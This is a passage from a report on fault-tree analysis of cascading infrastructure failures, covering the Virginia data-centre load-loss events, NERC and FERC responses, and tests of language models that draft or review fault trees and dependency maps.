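    - The site counts to three before it disconnects
  - Flywheel backup takes over (AND)
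    - A nearby fault causes a dip
    - The site uses a flywheel and diesel engine

Only the lightning arrester failed. The relays, reconnection equipment and counters all worked as their owners intended, so this is the kind of case Leveson describes, in which working parts interact to cause harm.

NERC's table of times also shows which settings would have prevented the counters from reaching their limit. The six dips came at 0, 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2 and 81.7 seconds. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, and no ten-second period contained more than two, so no counter would have reached a limit of five dips a minute or three in ten seconds. If the line had made only its first, simultaneous attempt to reconnect, there would have been just two dips.

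Each remedy has a drawback. A more tolerant counter exposes computers and cooling equipment to more dips, and with fewer attempts to restore it, a line may stay out of service after a fault that would soon have cleared. Data centre owners set the counter and utilities set the number of attempts, which helps to explain why nobody had compared the two settings.

The choice of top event also determines whether the counter appears as a protection or a cause. For a data centre's owner, the move to backup power was a barrier that worked, because the computers kept running. In a tree with "computers lose power" at the top, the counter would appear only as protection. It becomes a cause of trouble only in the grid operator's tree, and only because many sites use it. A commentary in POWER Magazine explains that builders copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnect together. The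 San Francisco case is similar, because stopping to ask is a precaution when one car does it but can block a city when hundreds do.

### A larger repeat in 2026

About 1,500 megawatts of demand disconnected in the same area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a wire pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line. The relays again worked correctly, and about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand moved to backup power. PJM calls this the largest event of its kind it has experienced.

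This time, the first loss of load appears to have caused a second. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings together with Dominion's own analysis. In those findings, 2,970 megawatts of load left the grid first, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused a further 1,099 megawatts to leave. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought supply and demand back within the permitted range in nine minutes, and customers reconnected within half an hour.

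The timing of the second loss is uncertain. Dominion logged it at 07:57:40, but PJM's chart shows that demand had already fallen by almost 3,800 megawatts at 07:56:45, nearly a minute earlier. The two losses also add up to about 4,070 megawatts, more than the total either company gives. High voltage is a plausible cause, but confirming the order of events would require better-matched records.

### NERC's alerts

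In September 2025, NERC issued an alert asking grid companies how they dealt with large new loads. One result, reported in SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, was that for 77% of the data-centre demand NERC evaluated, grid models could not predict how the sites would behave in a disturbance. In January 2026, NERC (2026) announced a second incident review, about cryptocurrency mines that had reduced their demand during voltage dips.

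On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden drops and swings in demand that happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to react. In a tree for the grid, control-room operators are therefore a weak barrier against the first loss, though they can still limit what follows.

The alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They include:

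- collecting the voltage and timing settings at which each site disconnects and reconnects
- studying what would happen if many sites reduced their demand together
- testing sites before they start operating
- installing recorders that capture what each site does during a fault
- setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres

The first two would supply much of what the fault tree above needs. Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to take the actions.

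On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that NERC must also submit a plan for a second set by 1 March 2027.

The draft standards would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

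The first set of standards will not specify how large a dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. Meanwhile, PJM has proposed its own rules, which The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* says are meant to prevent a repeat of the July event.

### What hindsight can show

Both cascades fit into trees, so the method can represent a full request queue and a counter that works too well. This is weak evidence, though, that an analyst would have found either cascade in advance. An analyst who knows that the request queue filled up will include it in the tree, but in November 2025 the same analyst would have had to pick it out from every other channel that the cars shared.

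What people knew before the event is a fairer test of whether the failure was foreseeable. According to Fortune (2025), city officials had reported dozens of stationary robotaxis blocking traffic before the state approved the service. An October 2025 paper quoted by Smart Cities Dive urged regulators to check, before an emergency arose, whether robotaxi companies could meet their obligations. The same article quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman calling the failure "entirely foreseeable", though he wrote this the day after it happened.

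An analyst could therefore have known that the cars sometimes stopped and requested help, and that a large power cut would trigger many requests at once. Predicting whether the queue would overflow required staffing figures that Waymo still doesn't disclose. Waymo's own experience suggested that it wouldn't, since the confirmation system had worked well in smaller outages.

The events in Virginia allow a stricter test because a similar event happened again. An analyst who drew a tree from NERC's review in early 2025 would have included a branch for sites that disconnect when the voltage drops, which covers the first loss in July 2026. The tree would probably have had no branch for the second loss, because in 2024 the voltage rose by 7% and NERC didn't report that any site disconnected as a result. To find that branch, the analyst would have had to ask what each site does when the voltage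 is too high, a question prompted by the guide words "too much" and "too little" in a hazard and operability study.

The two records also can't provide branch probabilities. Power cuts that didn't overwhelm the queue, and line faults that data centres tolerated, seldom lead to a hearing or an incident review, so nobody outside the companies can count them.

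## Checking the trees, including those drafted by language models

Analysts can test a tree against a recorded cascade only after the harm has happened. Before that, the best test is a review by someone who didn't build the trees, because builders tend to see what they meant to draw. The reviewer needs the dependency map, the trees and the sources of the numbers. Five checks make up most of the review, and the pumping station example falls short on each.

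| Check | Where the pumping station falls short |
|---|---|
| Someone could observe and count the top event | A day when the taps run dry may not count as a peak-demand day |
| Every dependency on the map appears in a tree | The tank sensor has no event of its own in the fault tree |
| Each shared cause has one name and appears wherever it matters | The same sensor also serves the fallback rule and the operator's screen |
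| Each number has a source and a range | The fallback rule's 0.01 has neither |
| A date or a change triggers a revision | Nobody has said what happens when the supplier updates the scheduler |

The top event depends on a definition of peak-demand days that can exclude the kind of day the tree describes. A day counts as peak-demand if measured use reaches 90% of pumping capacity. If a wrong schedule keeps the pumps off all day, the district gets only the eight hours of water in the tank, about a third of what it wanted. Measured use is then far below the threshold, so the company's records would leave that day out. Measuring use only while the taps are running would fix this.

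### An arrow missing from the map

The reviewer checks the dependencies by ticking off each arrow on the map against the trees. The arrow from the tank sensor to the scheduler has no event of its own in the fault tree, because the 0.01 probability of a wrong schedule already includes its failures.

Ticking off the arrows on the map can't reveal a missing one, so the reviewer should also ask where each node gets what it uses or passes on. The controller sends the tank level to the operator, and its fallback rule refills the tank when the level drops too low, but no arrow on the map shows the tank level reaching the controller.

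Suppose the sensor freezes at "full" early on 1% of peak-demand days, while the tank really is full. The frozen reading misleads the operator, as in the event tree, and also keeps the fallback rule from starting the pumps. This adds three minimal cut sets:

| New minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| No schedule produced, sensor frozen | 0.00002 |
| Link down in the morning, sensor frozen | 0.00005 |
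| Wrong schedule, limit check misses it, sensor frozen | 0.00001 |

The probability that the tank empties rises by about 25%, from 0.000325 to 0.000405. The sensor also belongs on the summer test list, because a frozen sensor can empty the tank even if the generator, the limit check and the fallback rule all work.

The sensor should have the same name in every tree. If one analyst calls it "level sensor" and another calls it "tank reading", software will treat the two names as independent events, and the station will look safer than it is.

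### Sources, ranges and revision

A reviewer with little time should start with the numbers that could change the result most. If the fallback rule's failure probability could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the probability of the top event, excluding the sensor, ranges from about 0.00026 to 0.00096. The company can narrow this range fairly cheaply by withholding the schedule from a spare controller and seeing whether the fallback rule takes over. About 300 tests without a failure would support an upper bound of 0.01 on the rule's failure probability, and a test rig could run several a day.

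A number can have a good source and still go out of date, for example when the supplier replaces the scheduler. The trees therefore need a review date and a list of changes that bring it forward. For the pumping station, these could include:

- a new version of the scheduler
- a change to the controller's limits or the alarm level
- a new electricity tariff that shifts pumping to other hours
- another site for the night operator to watch
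- any incident in which a barrier failed, even if the taps kept running

### How far expert teams differ

Two competent analysts can draw different trees that both pass all these checks. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre set several teams the same problems to see how much their analyses differed. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four such exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and sequences of events.

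In the exercise on common-cause failures, ten teams analysed a backup water supply at the Grohnde nuclear plant in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error, which Poucet (1988) describes in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise*. In a later American study, described by the US nuclear regulator (the NRC), several teams applied each method of estimating human error, so differences between methods could be separated from differences between the people using them.

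Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues (1989) wrote in *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a report for Greenpeace, that teams analysing dependent failures in the same system can get results several orders of magnitude apart. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but a later exercise by specialists also found that dependent failures were the main source of disagreement.

Porthin, Shin and colleagues (2023) describe that exercise in *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*. Six organisations separately modelled the protection system of a fictional reactor, using the same description and the same invented failure data. Their first results showed "extreme variability" because they had made different assumptions about which components could fail together. After they agreed on one way to group the components, their estimates of the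 probability that the shutdown signal fails ranged from 0.000237 to 0.00054, a factor of 2.3.

Part of the remaining difference arose because two teams treated any shared failure of four or more of the 16 input modules as a failure of all 16. They did this because no available software could handle every combination of failures. The shortcut made the modules' contribution to the risk about ten times larger than in the other models. The teams also interpreted the given probability of a software failure differently. Five applied it to each module, while the sixth divided it among the modules. A reviewer should therefore check what each number applies to as well as where it came from.

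The teams then assumed that the system's two halves could never fail from a shared cause. The probability of losing the shutdown signal fell by a factor of roughly 1,000 or more, to between 0.00000012 and 0.00000034. The six results were again within a factor of three, so the teams agreed almost as closely as before. Agreement between analysts is therefore weak evidence for an assumption they share. For example, two analysts who both overlooked the tank sensor would agree on 0.000325.

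Comparing models still exposed mistakes, including misread units and wrong test settings. Porthin and colleagues recommend that a regulator or another independent party build its own model, even a simplified one. They also found that simple and detailed models gave essentially the same results when the assumptions matched. A small water company could ask the reviewer to sketch a rough tree before seeing the original, and then compare the minimal cut sets of the two trees.

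### The chatbot that left out a pair

Language models can also draft and review trees. In an early test, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), of the French electricity company EDF, asked Microsoft Copilot for a fault tree of a system that needs at least two of its three components (A, B and C) to work. Any two failures stop such a system, so the tree should include three pairs of failures. Copilot included A with B and A with C but left out B with C. If each component failed independently with probability 0.001, the incomplete tree would put the probability of system failure at about 2 in a million instead of 3 in a million.

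*Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction and maintenance* reports that researchers asked a chatbot to look for errors in a tree that omitted one pair, and it replied that the tree was correct. It found the missing pair only after they changed the description to "any two out of three".

The review also misread each AND gate as two components working, although in a fault tree it means two components failing. This did no harm here because the pairs in a two-out-of-three system are the same either way. But when asked about a system that fails only if all three components fail, the chatbot said it had no redundancy, although any one working component keeps it running. Tests of a model should therefore include systems for which confusing "works" with "fails" changes the answer.

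These failures are now history. A footnote in the paper says that newer models answered all the questions correctly at the first attempt. However, a three-component system described in two lines is a very small test. A correct answer shows that the model can turn a clear description into gates, which is only part of what a good tree requires:

- **Valid format.** Software can open the file, every gate is of a known type, and no event leads back to itself.
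- **Correct logic.** The gates combine events as the description says.
- **Completeness.** The tree includes every important way in which the top event can happen.

Software can check the format completely. It can also check the logic of a small tree against an exact description, because there are few combinations to test (only eight for the three-component system). Rychkov and colleagues call for automatic tools to verify trees, and these would help most with format and logic. Completeness can't be proved from the files alone, because checking it requires comparing the tree with the real station. For example, the station's tree without the sensor is wrong even though its format is valid and it follows its description exactly.

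### JFTA-Bench

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can use a finished fault tree to find faults. It contains 126 trees in a text format, averaging 140 nodes each, on subjects such as power and aerospace. Experts drafted three by hand, language models drafted the rest from those examples, and experts reviewed the results.

In each test, the model receives a tree and questions a simulated user who has a broken system. The user gives vague answers and at some point corrects an earlier statement. The model passes only if it finds exactly the right set of faults and a remedy for each within a limited number of turns. The full set contains 3,130 cases, averaging about 41 turns each. The scores below come from a sample of 372 cases.

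| Model | All cases | One or two faults | Five or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 34.4% | 24.6% |

Only 13 cases separate the top three models, which is too few to rank them. All five models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

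The types of error may be more useful. Misreading the structure of the tree caused only 7 to 16% of the errors. For four of the five models, about half or more were planning errors, such as repeating a question the user had already answered. The models also confused answers from before the user's correction with answers from after it. If a water company used such an assistant to diagnose faults at night, it would make sense for the software to keep the operator's answers in a separate checklist, so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct them from a long conversation.

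The format can handle shared causes because each node has a unique identifier, and a branch that needs an existing node links to it instead of copying it. Software can then recognise the tank sensor as one event wherever it appears. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the format also led to more correct answers than a plain list of nodes and connections, which took about two and a half times as much text.

### Tying each dependency to evidence

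JFTA-Bench starts with a finished tree, so it doesn't show whether a model can work out what belongs in one. *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) studies this earlier step by using language models to draft dependency maps from technical documents.

Three language models read the same document separately, and each must cite the passage behind every component and dependency it proposes. A later step checks whether the passage supports the proposal and whether the dependency runs in the right direction. The framework then identifies names that refer to the same component and merges the duplicates. A person makes the final decision with the cited passage in view.

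They tested the automatic part on nine documents about gas, water and electricity systems. The number of proposed dependencies shrank at every stage:

| Stage | Dependencies remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the three models | 3,215 |
| Supported by the cited passage | 1,504 |
| Both ends matched to a component automatically | 403 |
| Allowed by the framework's rules | 231 |
| After merging duplicates | 221 |

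The researchers had also read the documents themselves and listed 284 components and 102 dependencies. The framework found 197 of the components (69%). It linked the right components in the right direction for only four of the dependencies, and identified the right kind of relationship for only one of those four.

These scores probably understate what language models can do. The researchers tested only small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The scoring required names to match almost exactly, so "waste water treatment plant" did not match "wastewater treatment plant". The researchers' own list left out ambiguous cases, so some proposals counted as wrong may have been right. The researchers have not yet measured how much human review improves the result or how long it takes.

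Even so, listing components was much easier than connecting them, and a fault tree depends on the connections, so a company that uses a model for this work should check those first. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the model had found every dependency, because the reference list contained only those that the documents clearly supported. It would leave out, for example, a technician who asks a chatbot for controller settings.

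### Why a second model may miss the same thing

A second model asked to check the draft may miss the first model's errors. If both models read the same manual, and the manual doesn't say where the controller gets the tank level, both may leave out the arrow from the sensor. Nurjahan and colleagues therefore count models that agree about one passage as several readings of a single piece of evidence. Models can also share errors because of how their developers trained them, as the tests of correlated failures showed. The wording of the request matters too. The EDF chatbot missed the same pair when drafting and when reviewing, and both requests lacked the word "any".

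A second model is more useful for adding candidates than for confirming them. Only six of the 221 dependencies came from more than one model, so keeping only the ones that models agreed on would have discarded 97% of the list before anyone looked at it. The company needs other kinds of evidence to find what the manual leaves out, such as an interview with the night operator or a walk round the station. The framework can accept both, although the test used one document for each site.

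Rychkov and colleagues ask how many errors an AI reviewer would have to find, and how many false alarms would be acceptable, but don't answer either question. A company can measure how many errors a reviewer finds and how many false alarms it raises by planting errors. Suppose the company removes one event from each of 20 copies of a tree, mixes them with unaltered copies, and gives them all to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds 18 of the 20 errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68 to 99%. The same test works for a human reviewer. For both, it probably overestimates how many real errors they would find, because somebody has to think of an event before removing it, while real omissions can be things nobody thought of, like the arrow from the sensor to the controller in the pumping station's map.
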